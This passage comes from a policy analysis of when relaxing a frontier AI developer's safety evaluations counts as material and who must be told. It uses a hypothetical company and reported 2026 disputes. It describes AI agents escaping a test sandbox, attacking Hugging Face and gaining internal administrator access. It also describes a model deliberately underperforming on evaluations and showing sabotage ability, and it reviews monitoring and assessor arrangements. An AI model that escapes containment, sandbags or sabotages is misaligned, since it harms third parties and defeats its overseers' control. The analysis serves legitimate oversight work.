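| Corrects a typing error in the system prompt | No | Yes | No | No | No |

No change is material under all five definitions. The relaxed filter comes closest. Zhu's definition would also include it if Larkfield's framework had promised to block 95% of dangerous answers and Larkfield had then changed that figure. The typing error is material only under the component trigger, which has no minimum size.

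Zhu's definition covers deleting the trial from the framework but not skipping it. That is reasonable in a study of how developers revise their documents, but a law that adopted the definition would also have to cover failures to follow the framework.

The scoring correction is harder to classify. Larkfield promised in its framework to count correct answers, and the faulty script also counted blank ones, so the correction restores the promised method. The FDA usually doesn't require a new filing when a software change only returns a device to its cleared specification. But the correction also changes the result from 126, a fail, to 115, a pass. A reader would want to know about that even though Larkfield has done nothing wrong.

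### Running both tests on the same model

A further definition would measure the effect of a new test directly. The developer runs the old and new protocols on the same model and reports the change if they would lead to different decisions:

- material if decision(old protocol, model) ≠ decision(new protocol, same model)

"Decision" has to include more than whether to release the model. If Larkfield would have brought in outside experts after a high score on the old test but doesn't after the score on the new one, the decisions differ even if it would have released the model in both cases.

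The swap is plainly material under this definition, because the model fails on the old questions and passes on the new ones. Larkfield could also find out how much easier the test has become by running both sets on four earlier models:

| Model | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 32% |
| B | 52% | 42% |
| C | 61% | 50% |
| D | 71% | 59% |
| New model | 63% | 52% |

A score of 60% on the old questions corresponds to about 49% on the new ones. If Larkfield had moved the limit to 49%, the swap would have been neutral, and the new model would still have failed. Because Larkfield kept the limit at 60%, three models that failed before now pass. A reader who saw the same "60%" in both system cards would assume that the standard hadn't changed.

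The earlier models matter because a comparison on one model can miss a relaxation. If the new model had scored 45% on the old questions and 36% on the new ones, it would have passed both, and Larkfield would have had nothing to report even though the test had become easier for the next model to pass.

Chance can also change the decision. Suppose a model answers 55% of such questions correctly in the long run. With 200 questions and independent answers, it passes about 91% of the time, so two runs of the same test lead to different decisions about 16% of the time. For a model that answers 60% correctly, the decisions differ about half the time. Larkfield should therefore publish the scores as well as the decisions, and repeat both tests when a score is near the limit.

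The comparison also fails when the old test is saturated. Larkfield's later model answered 194 of the 200 questions, so it failed the old test but passed the staff survey. Because the decisions differ, Larkfield would have to report that it had replaced the test. But every future model will also fail the old test, so the comparison can't show whether the survey is a good replacement. Larkfield would learn more by asking its scientists about older models that had already gone through an expert trial, without telling them the trial results.

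Sometimes the old test takes too much time or money to run on every model. Larkfield dropped the expert trial to save two weeks, and it can't find out whether the trial would have changed the decision without holding it. In such cases, the developer could run the old test on a sample of models, such as one in four chosen at random, and on any model that scores close to the limit on the new test. If it doesn't, it should have to report the change as material. If untested changes counted as immaterial, developers would have an incentive never to make the comparison.

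Some relaxations don't affect the decision. If Larkfield's staff replace outside biologists and reach the same conclusion, the comparison shows no difference, but the result is less independent. If Larkfield stops publishing its scores, its decisions may not change. Zhu's definition covers both changes if the framework promised outside biologists and published scores. The comparison is best suited to changes of method, where Zhu's definition is weakest.

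### Small changes that add up

Suppose Larkfield had relaxed its filter in fifteen steps of one percentage point, starting at 95%. At 95%, one dangerous request in 100 succeeds, and each step adds another 0.2 per 100. The first step raises the number of successes by 20%, and each later step raises it by a smaller percentage. If a change counted as material only when it raised successes by more than 25%, none of the steps would count, although together they quadruple the number of successes.

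Each change should be compared with a fixed starting point. The FDA tells makers to compare a modified device with the version in their most recently cleared filing, even if they have changed the device since. By this measure, Larkfield's second step would already be material, because it brings the total increase to 40%. Under the nuclear rule, by contrast, the safety report used to judge a change includes the operator's earlier changes, so the wording of the rule, at least, could allow a series of minimal increases to add up to a large one.

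The starting point has to move eventually, or a developer would be comparing its latest system with one from years ago. But Larkfield should be able to reset it only by repeating the full evaluation and publishing the results. Errors can also build up when the tests change. If Larkfield replaces its questions every year and compares each set only with the previous one, an error of two points a year becomes ten points after five years. Running each new set on the same earlier models would reveal the accumulated error.

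Changes made at the same time can also interact. Larkfield might relax its filter in the same week it connects the model to a tool for ordering laboratory supplies. Each change might be acceptable by itself, but together they let someone obtain both the instructions and the materials. The FDA tells device makers to assess simultaneous changes separately and together, and to describe the smaller changes made since the last clearance when they file for a larger change.

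Stricter monitoring may offset a looser filter, but only if it stops the same people the filter used to stop. It is safer to treat a mixed change as a relaxation, as Zhu does when coding a commitment, and let the developer explain why the overall risk hasn't risen.

### Improving a test without waiting for permission

If developers have to report every change to a test, they may keep using bad tests. Reviewers raised this objection to the nuclear rule in 1999. In comments published by the NRC, they warned that the criterion on methods could become a "zero increase" constraint and recommended wording based on "a minimal departure". The final rule doesn't use that phrase, but its exception for results that are conservative or essentially the same allows some leeway.

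The NRC now proposes to relax the criterion. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* explains that operators could change methods in ways that previously needed the NRC's review if they adopted an acceptable programme for checking those methods and estimating their uncertainty. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC issued the proposal in July 2026 and that its chairman hoped the commission would review a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027.

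This is some evidence that approving each method separately is too rigid, even for reactors, which change far more slowly than AI models. It isn't strong evidence, because the proposal is part of a much larger overhaul that followed a presidential order to revise the NRC's regulations. The chairman has said the NRC wants to remove "unnecessary conservatism", but that doesn't show the criterion on methods was unnecessary.

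Approval before every change would be even less practical for AI. Device makers must notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling a device, according to FindLaw's copy of the regulation, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1. Disclosure causes much less delay than approval because the developer can start using the new test immediately and publish the comparison alongside its results.

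Device law also lets the FDA and a device's maker agree on changes in advance. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA can clear a "predetermined change control plan" for a device, and the maker then doesn't have to file again for changes consistent with the plan. The agency may require the plan to include performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended. Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024) added this exemption to the FDA's own regulation.

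Larkfield could publish a similar plan for its biology test. It might commit to replacing the questions every January, running the old and new sets on the same four earlier models, and moving the limit so that every model that failed before still fails. A replacement that followed the plan would need only a log entry. If Larkfield found that the equivalent score was 49% but kept the limit at 60%, it would have departed from the plan and would have to report a material change. Such a plan works for routine changes, but not for a new kind of test whose results Larkfield doesn't yet know how to interpret.

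### A workable definition

Each of these definitions has gaps, but the gaps are in different places, so a combination would work better than any one of them. A developer could treat a change as a material relaxation if at least one of these is true:

- It drops, narrows or delays a promised evaluation, or makes it less independent, less binding or less public, whether or not it edits the promise.
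- It changes how it runs or scores an evaluation, and the new method is less cautious than the old one on the same models.
- The measured risk of the deployed system has risen by more than a preset amount since the last full evaluation.
- It hasn't made the comparison needed to decide.

Of the eight changes in the table, only fixing the typing error would clearly fall outside this definition, provided Larkfield checked that the fix didn't affect the model's behaviour. The corrected scoring script would meet the definition because it makes the model look safer, but Larkfield could explain that it had only repaired the test. Having to report a change needn't imply that the developer did anything wrong.

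The definition still requires judgement. Somebody has to choose the preset amount, and measurements can detect only the risks the developer tests for, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

A definition this broad could produce too many reports. The eight revisions for which Zhu had a developer's account to examine averaged 49 material changes each, counting only changes to documents. Nuclear operators, who face a similar problem, need approval only for changes that meet one of the eight criteria, but they must record the others and send the NRC brief descriptions of them. Larkfield could similarly log the typing error in one line and save its full explanations for changes that meet the definition. Readers could then ignore the log unless they had a reason to check it.

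Reports can usually leave out dangerous information, which developers might also object to disclosing. Whether a change is material depends on its effect, not on the content of the test, so Larkfield can report that models score about ten points lower on its new questions without printing any of them. An exception is a test for a threat that few people have thought of, because even the test's name might give someone the idea. Larkfield could still say publicly that it had relaxed a biology evaluation, without naming it.

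The developer will nearly always be the first to judge whether its own change is material. Nuclear operators and medical device makers also judge their own changes first, but they must keep evidence of how they decided. A nuclear operator must write down why a change didn't need approval, and a device maker must document its changes and show the records to an FDA investigator on request. Although these records don't prevent generous judgements, someone else can later use them to find such judgements and to tell a mistaken assessment from one that never took place.

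Larkfield could do this on a single page before each release, stating what it changed, which earlier system or test it used for comparison, and what the comparison showed. For the question swap, it would have had to record the 63% score on the old questions or admit that it hadn't run them.

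## Who should be told, and at what point?

Larkfield's one-page record is useful only if it reaches somebody who can still act on it. Suppose the company plans to release its model on 1 June and decides on 4 May to drop the expert trial. Its safety committee could reverse that decision the same afternoon. An outside laboratory that wanted to hold its own trial would need about four weeks, so it would have to hear on 4 May. A hospital could learn of the change on release day and simply put off its upgrade. For any recipient:

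- latest useful notice = date of the decision it could affect − time it needs to act

| Recipient | What it can do | Detail it needs | Latest useful notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety body | Reject the change or ask for another test | All scores, reasons and settings | Before the change takes effect |
| Board | Overrule management | The safety body's advice, including dissent | Before management acts on the decision |
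| External assessor | Test the model or check the developer's evidence | The model, the methods and the raw results | About four weeks before the decision; later for checking records |
| Government institute | Run its own tests and warn other agencies | The same, plus the release date | About a month before release; later for warnings |
| Customers | Keep an older version or add safeguards | The exact version and the size of the effect | Before they upgrade, though later notice still helps |
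| Employees | Object, supply missing facts or report a breach | What the company promised and what it did | Before the decision to object; any time to report |
| Public | Avoid the product or demand an explanation | What changed, why and who agreed | By release, though later notice still helps |

Sometimes the decision that matters comes before a model's release. METR, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), argued that a company could create unacceptable risks by using a powerful model internally, or even by storing its weights, because someone might steal them. IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reported that on 20 September 2026 a model OpenAI was training used a network misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet, and that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. If OpenAI had weakened a test of that model's containment,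 disclosing the change at release would have been too late.

### Inside the company

The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 cover a model's research, internal deployment and external deployment. Relaxing the same test can matter more at one stage than at another. During research, IT之家 explains, OpenAI keeps frontier models in restricted environments without live internet access. Once a model is in internal use, employees can connect it to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. If staff shorten a test of whether a model leaks confidential data, that may do little harm while the model has no such data and nowhere to send it, but the safety body needs to know before anyone connects the model to Slack.

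In September OpenAI proposed an earlier checkpoint, which would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. If the documentation listed the evaluations behind each claim, a reviewer could see when an evaluation had disappeared between two checkpoints. OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone has to know that there is a reason to give the order.

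OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't stop a release by itself, because it only advises and leadership can reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee would therefore need to hear of a disagreement, and the reasons on both sides, before the release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control, doubts that the nonprofit has the staff and access to oversee the company properly, but acknowledges that much of the relevant information isn't public.

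In their frameworks, most developers promise little independent oversight of safety decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score for risk governance was 20%. The median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic (75%) described a similar post in detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

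These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with a good risk officer and a vague framework would score badly. The gap still doesn't look like a technical problem, because a company that adopted the best governance practice found among the twelve would score 75%. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. A framework could therefore require staff to report a skipped test without ensuring that the recipient can act on the report.

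### Assessors who work inside the company

An external assessor that receives a notice can run the missing test or check whether the developer's reason for dropping it is sound. Checking the reason often takes more access. An assessor can test a model through an ordinary API, but to judge whether biologists really had "already tried a nearly identical model", it needs their results and a description of both models.

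In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access to its systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November the company named its first four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four will examine models or evaluations from the inside, but their tasks are quite different:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.
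- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining the evaluations OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

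Transluce is the most likely of the four to notice a relaxed test, because it will see the evaluations, their results and the safety documentation that relies on them. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI skipped a promised evaluation, an assessor might notice, but only by chance. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, would come closer to such a check, since OpenAI intends to show how evaluation results affect its release decisions.

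The access also falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't already approved. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards for embedded assessments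 yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These limits matter more for skipped tests than for bad results. A completed test leaves transcripts and scores, but the only record of a cancelled one may be a message such as "let's drop the trial this time", which the assessors can't see.

### What the assessors may publish

Suppose an approved employee tells Apollo that OpenAI cancelled a promised evaluation. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule is a reasonable protection against gossip, since the employee may be wrong. But Apollo would find it hard to establish independently that an evaluation never happened, because it would need a complete record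 of OpenAI's evaluations to show that one is missing.

OpenAI has given up some control over what assessors write. The contracts excerpted in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Transluce now has editorial control of its report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors may tell readers if redactions affect their conclusions.

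A more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it examined a model that OpenAI later decided not to release, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, readers would learn nothing about that model from its report. OpenAI may want to protect security and trade secrets, but the restriction also covers harmless findings.

The board's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. This arrangement is sensible if the committee has the time and expertise to read a technical report and challenge management over it. If Not For Private Gain is right that the nonprofit lacks staff, the most sensitive findings will go to a body that can't do much with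 them.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of it, or let the company set different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Different terms aren't necessarily suspicious, since Goodfire needs different access from Transluce to do its job. The point about the final say is stronger, although the assessors' right to publish OpenAI's refusals gives the company a reason not to use that power.

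OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that six companies had signed the voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI's four assessments could plausibly meet the commitment to independent assessment without fulfilling Altman's promise of employee-like access.

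### How long an assessor needs

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the outside researchers who investigated had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as significantly less reliable than human researchers. An assessor who is told late may still produce a report, but with less checking.

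A common estimate is that testing a new model takes 20 business days. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, found that figure in both the EU's code of practice and AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations. METR had almost exactly that long with GPT-5. It got access on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR had found something alarming, OpenAI would have had six days to understand it, fix it and retest, or else postpone the launch. The schedule therefore needs some time after testing ends when the developer can still change its plans.

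Assessments on a regular schedule avoid some of this pressure. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, whether or not they planned to release them, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so a developer can't shorten it by launching a model earlier. However, the companies approved what private information METR could disclose, so the public benefited less from the schedule than METR did.

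GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a concern. Quarterly reports would suit most changes to evaluations, but they could come too late if a developer cancels a promised test two weeks before launch. The assessor needs to be told about that kind of change when the developer decides on it. The assessor also needs some influence over what the developer does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little effect on developers' decisions.

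### Government testers

A government institute is a good recipient for reports of changes too sensitive to publish, because it can do things that private assessors can't, such as compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons or warn the agencies that protect power grids. It needs the model, the developer's own results, and an account of what the developer didn't test, so that it doesn't use its month of testing to repeat the evaluations that went well.

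The US government has asked frontier developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, according to Semafor. That is about as long as the EU code's 20 business days. The framework concerns cybersecurity risks, and the White House, which discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't plan to publish the details. A government tester who receives Larkfield's model under such a framework might examine its hacking skills thoroughly and never learn that Larkfield had cancelled a biology trial.

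Semafor, citing Politico, also reports that the vetting would cover only US developers' top products and exempt lower-cost AI software. Price is at best a rough guide to danger. A cheap model may be less capable, but it may also have weaker safeguards, and users can remove those safeguards entirely if the developer lets them download the weights. An exemption based on capability would take more work to administer because someone would have to measure capability first.

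Safety advocates objected to the secrecy, and Semafor compares it unfavourably with drug approvals and car safety tests, which aren't secret. But Semafor also argues that there isn't much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the government may have good reason to keep what it learns about offensive hacking to itself. The concern about hacking is a fair argument for keeping the test questions and some of the results secret, but not the rules on which models the government tests, how long it has to test them and what happens if it finds a problem. Publishing those rules would let anyone check whether a developer had followed them, and it wouldn't help an attacker.

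A foreign institute is a less dependable recipient. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the UK's AI Security Institute, then reversed that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends trusted channels through which countries can share findings about risks. A channel that one government can close with a request isn't fully trustworthy, so a developer that normally relies on the institute should say publicly when it has released a model without the institute's tests.

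### Customers and other developers

Customers can decide when to adopt a release, even though they can't stop it. The hospital that uses Larkfield's model could stay on the previous version for a month, add its own filter or keep the new model away from patients. To choose, it needs a more specific notice than "We have updated our safety testing." It needs to know which version the change affects, which evaluations no longer apply, how large the effect is and how long the old version will remain available.

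Notice after release still helps customers, because the risk continues for as long as they use the model. It helps less each week, as they build products on the new version and find it harder to switch back. A notice sent to thousands of customers won't stay confidential for long, so the developer should write it as if for the public and leave out details that would help an attacker.

Other developers may need to know too. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, observe that researchers who find a flaw often report it to only one developer, even though it affects others. They propose a coordination centre that would pass standardised reports to everyone concerned. A fault in an evaluation can also affect several developers. If Larkfield stops using a popular test because its models have learned to recognise it, five other companies may still be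 relying on that test to clear their own models. They need to know why Larkfield dropped the test more than they need its scores, and the reason remains useful long after Larkfield's release.

### Employees as recipients and as sources

Employees are often the only people who can tell that a developer's account is incomplete. But a biologist who knows that managers cancelled a trial may not know that the framework promised it, and a lawyer who knows about the promise may assume that the trial took place. A developer can fix this by telling its staff about every departure from the framework and the reason for it. This takes little effort, and anyone who knows that the reason is wrong can object before the release.

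If the company ignores the objection, the employee can raise it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* encourages staff to report anything that might violate a law or the company's own policies, or that could seriously endanger customers or society, and has a separate procedure for AI safety concerns. Staff can use an anonymous telephone line, and OpenAI tells them they have the right to report to government agencies, including the office of California's Attorney General. Since that office enforces SB 53, it is the obvious place to report a skipped evaluation.

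In an undated article, AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public commitment from any frontier developer. It added that Anthropic had released a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published theirs. AIWI had evaluated OpenAI's policy and discussed it with the company, so it knew that policy better than most.

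People can still be afraid to report even when they have a written right to do so. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. thezvi argues that the dismissals, whether or not they were justified, may discourage others from talking to assessors. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, described seeing auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access after Altman had promised them much more.

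Whistleblowing also tends to come late. Employees usually try internal channels first, and they take a considerable personal risk if they go outside the company. By the time a regulator has heard them and asked the company for records, the model may have been on sale for months. Whistleblowing works better as a check on the other notices than as a replacement for them, because a developer has more reason to report accurately if it expects its staff to contradict a false account.

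### What should stay confidential

Public notice lets people check whether the other recipients did their jobs, even though the public can't run the missing trial and few readers would want Larkfield's raw scores. If Larkfield tells only its safety committee, an assessor and a government institute, each may assume that another has dealt with the matter. Once Larkfield publishes the change and names the recipients, a journalist can ask all three what they did.

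Developers do have to keep some things confidential. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce gives developers advance warning of security vulnerabilities that malicious people could exploit and that the developer can feasibly fix, but it puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. A skipped or weakened evaluation is rarely a vulnerability in this sense. There is no patch to wait for, and an attacker who reads that Larkfield cancelled a trial still doesn't know how to misuse the model.

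So by release, Larkfield could publish which evaluation it changed, in which direction, why, and who outside the company has seen the details. Its assessor and the government institute would get the questions, transcripts and scores. The assessor could then compare the public statement with the full record and object if they don't match.

### Permission, consultation and emergencies

Approval in advance can prevent a bad change that notice afterwards could only help reverse. But approval causes delay, which carries its own risks if it applies only to the public release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a release without also delaying development and internal deployment, and mentions that Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the public for at least four months. During such a delay, a company can keep using a model that outsiders have had no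 chance to examine. Any requirement for permission should therefore apply before the first step that exposes people to the risk, which may be internal use.

Consultation is a milder option. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI studied how dangerous it could become if someone retrained it to cause harm. Outside assessors reviewed the method over several weeks and recommended changes. OpenAI listed the ones it adopted and explained why it rejected the rest. The assessors had no veto, but OpenAI had to answer them in writing while it could still change the experiment. This kind of consultation may be enough for most relaxed evaluations.

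A minimum testing period would protect assessors from pressure to meet launch dates, but it needs an exception for emergencies. Suppose a fault in Larkfield's current system lets 40 attacks a day succeed, and a new version fixes it. Testing the new version takes 20 business days (28 calendar days), so waiting would allow 1,120 more attacks. The untested version has a 10% chance of containing a new fault that would allow 100 attacks a day until testing finds it at the end of that period. Releasing it immediately would therefore allow 280 attacks on average, so Larkfield should not wait. If the current fault allowed only five attacks a day, waiting would allow 140, and Larkfield should finish testing first.

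Larkfield shouldn't make this judgement alone, because it could mistake pressure from a competitor's launch for an emergency. An outside auditor could decide within a day whether the current system is causing harm that the new version would reduce. The auditor should also ask whether Larkfield could disable the faulty feature or return to an older version, either of which might avoid both risks. An auditor that Larkfield pays will have some reason to agree with it, so each exception should be public, with the auditor's name and reasons. Readers could then see whether Larkfield was declaring emergencies too often.

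The exception should only postpone the tests. Larkfield would still complete all 20 days of testing after the release and withdraw the new version if it failed. This can't work for a model whose weights people can download, because Larkfield couldn't get the copies back. Average numbers of attacks are also little help in judging a fault that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone exploited it. In either case, the auditor should refuse the exception and tell Larkfield to switch off the faulty system while the tests continue.

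## Can a developer comply on paper while its safety gets worse?

A developer could give all of these notices on time and still become more dangerous, because the rules may not cover the change that makes it so. Two disputes about OpenAI in 2026 raise this possibility. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. In November California sued the company over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. No court has ruled on either dispute.

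### A clause with two readings

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 made it unlawful for a large developer to breach its own framework. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. But the model had passed the preset scores on all three of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks, so OpenAI couldn't rule out that capability and applied the rating as a precaution.

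OpenAI's framework requires, among other things, that a model rated High in cybersecurity have safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model working against its developers, for example by deceiving them, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

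OpenAI wrote in the system card that it monitored internal use asynchronously, so it couldn't prevent harm as it happened, and that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. But it argued that the requirement to have safeguards didn't apply. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the criterion didn't look ambiguous to him.

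| Are the safeguards required? | Model has long-range autonomy | Model lacks it | Nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project's reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's reading | Yes | No | Depends on who has to prove it |

The last column matters most, because OpenAI acknowledged having no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of its staff, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

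The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios set by Irregular, a security company. But in OpenAI's own simulated networks, it kept up long operations well enough that the company wrote of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's testers found that it was still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. Apollo Research found low rates of covert behaviour, but also found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier models. It sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about biology or chemistry, which makes a reassuring score on any proxy slightly less reliable.

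OpenAI applied two standards of proof in the same document. It added safeguards against hackers because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous if they used it, but it left out safeguards against misalignment because the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. If it had treated autonomy with the same caution as hacking, it would probably have needed both sets of safeguards, even on its own reading of the clause.

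In OpenAI's defense, its April 2025 framework was voluntary, and companies don't usually draft voluntary documents as carefully as contracts. OpenAI also disclosed its interpretation and the weakness of its monitoring alongside the release, when it could have left both out. It said its existing monitoring suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. But the Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

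OpenAI could probably have prevented the dispute by editing its framework in January. It would then have released the same model with the same monitoring and the same risk, and would clearly have complied. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made the related point that SB 53 requires a company only to choose its own plan, communicate honestly about it and follow it, "changing it as needed".

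The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no official finding appears to have followed. OpenAI said future versions of the framework would say more explicitly what it meant, but it had not published a new version by the end of November. If the question reaches a court, OpenAI's good faith may not protect it, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, while the Midas Project's main complaint is that OpenAI didn't do what it had promised.

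### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Agents running on these models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hundreds of them took part. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

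Johnston saw the breach as a vindication. He told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, that a model that had done this clearly had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now". The breach suggests that by July the misalignment safeguards were required on either reading of the clause, unless OpenAI could argue for a third reading, in which an internal test isn't an internal deployment. It doesn't show that Johnston was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model.

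Several experts also thought that the models had reached the Critical threshold, which would have required OpenAI to halt development under the framework. Johnston agreed but acknowledged some room for dispute. One route to Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the threshold, and said it would publish a technical report after completing its review.

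The duty to halt therefore depends on a classification that only OpenAI can make. While OpenAI is deciding, it hasn't clearly broken the rule, although the model is as dangerous during the review as it will be afterwards. If developers had to classify a model within, say, ten days of an incident like this, and treat it as Critical until then, a slow review would no longer postpone the safeguards.

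The breach of Hugging Face's systems may not have been a reportable incident under state law. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes Mackenzie Arnold, who concluded that it seemingly wouldn't qualify in California, New York or Illinois. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and the breach killed no one. Such a narrow definition keeps out trivial reports, but it may also exclude serious warnings like this one.

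### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI's foundation and operating company in San Francisco. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". It also alleges that OpenAI described its monitoring as robust and its test environments as secure enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage.

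California alleges that these statements were misleading. According to the complaint, OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it sells but deliberately removes or omits them during experiments and training. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. It also alleges that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that the company did not follow its internal policies.

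OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His first point may help against the nuisance claim, since a court could ask whether anyone in the industry knew how to test such models safely. It doesn't answer the claim about misleading statements, because other companies' difficulties don't affect whether OpenAI described its own tests accurately.

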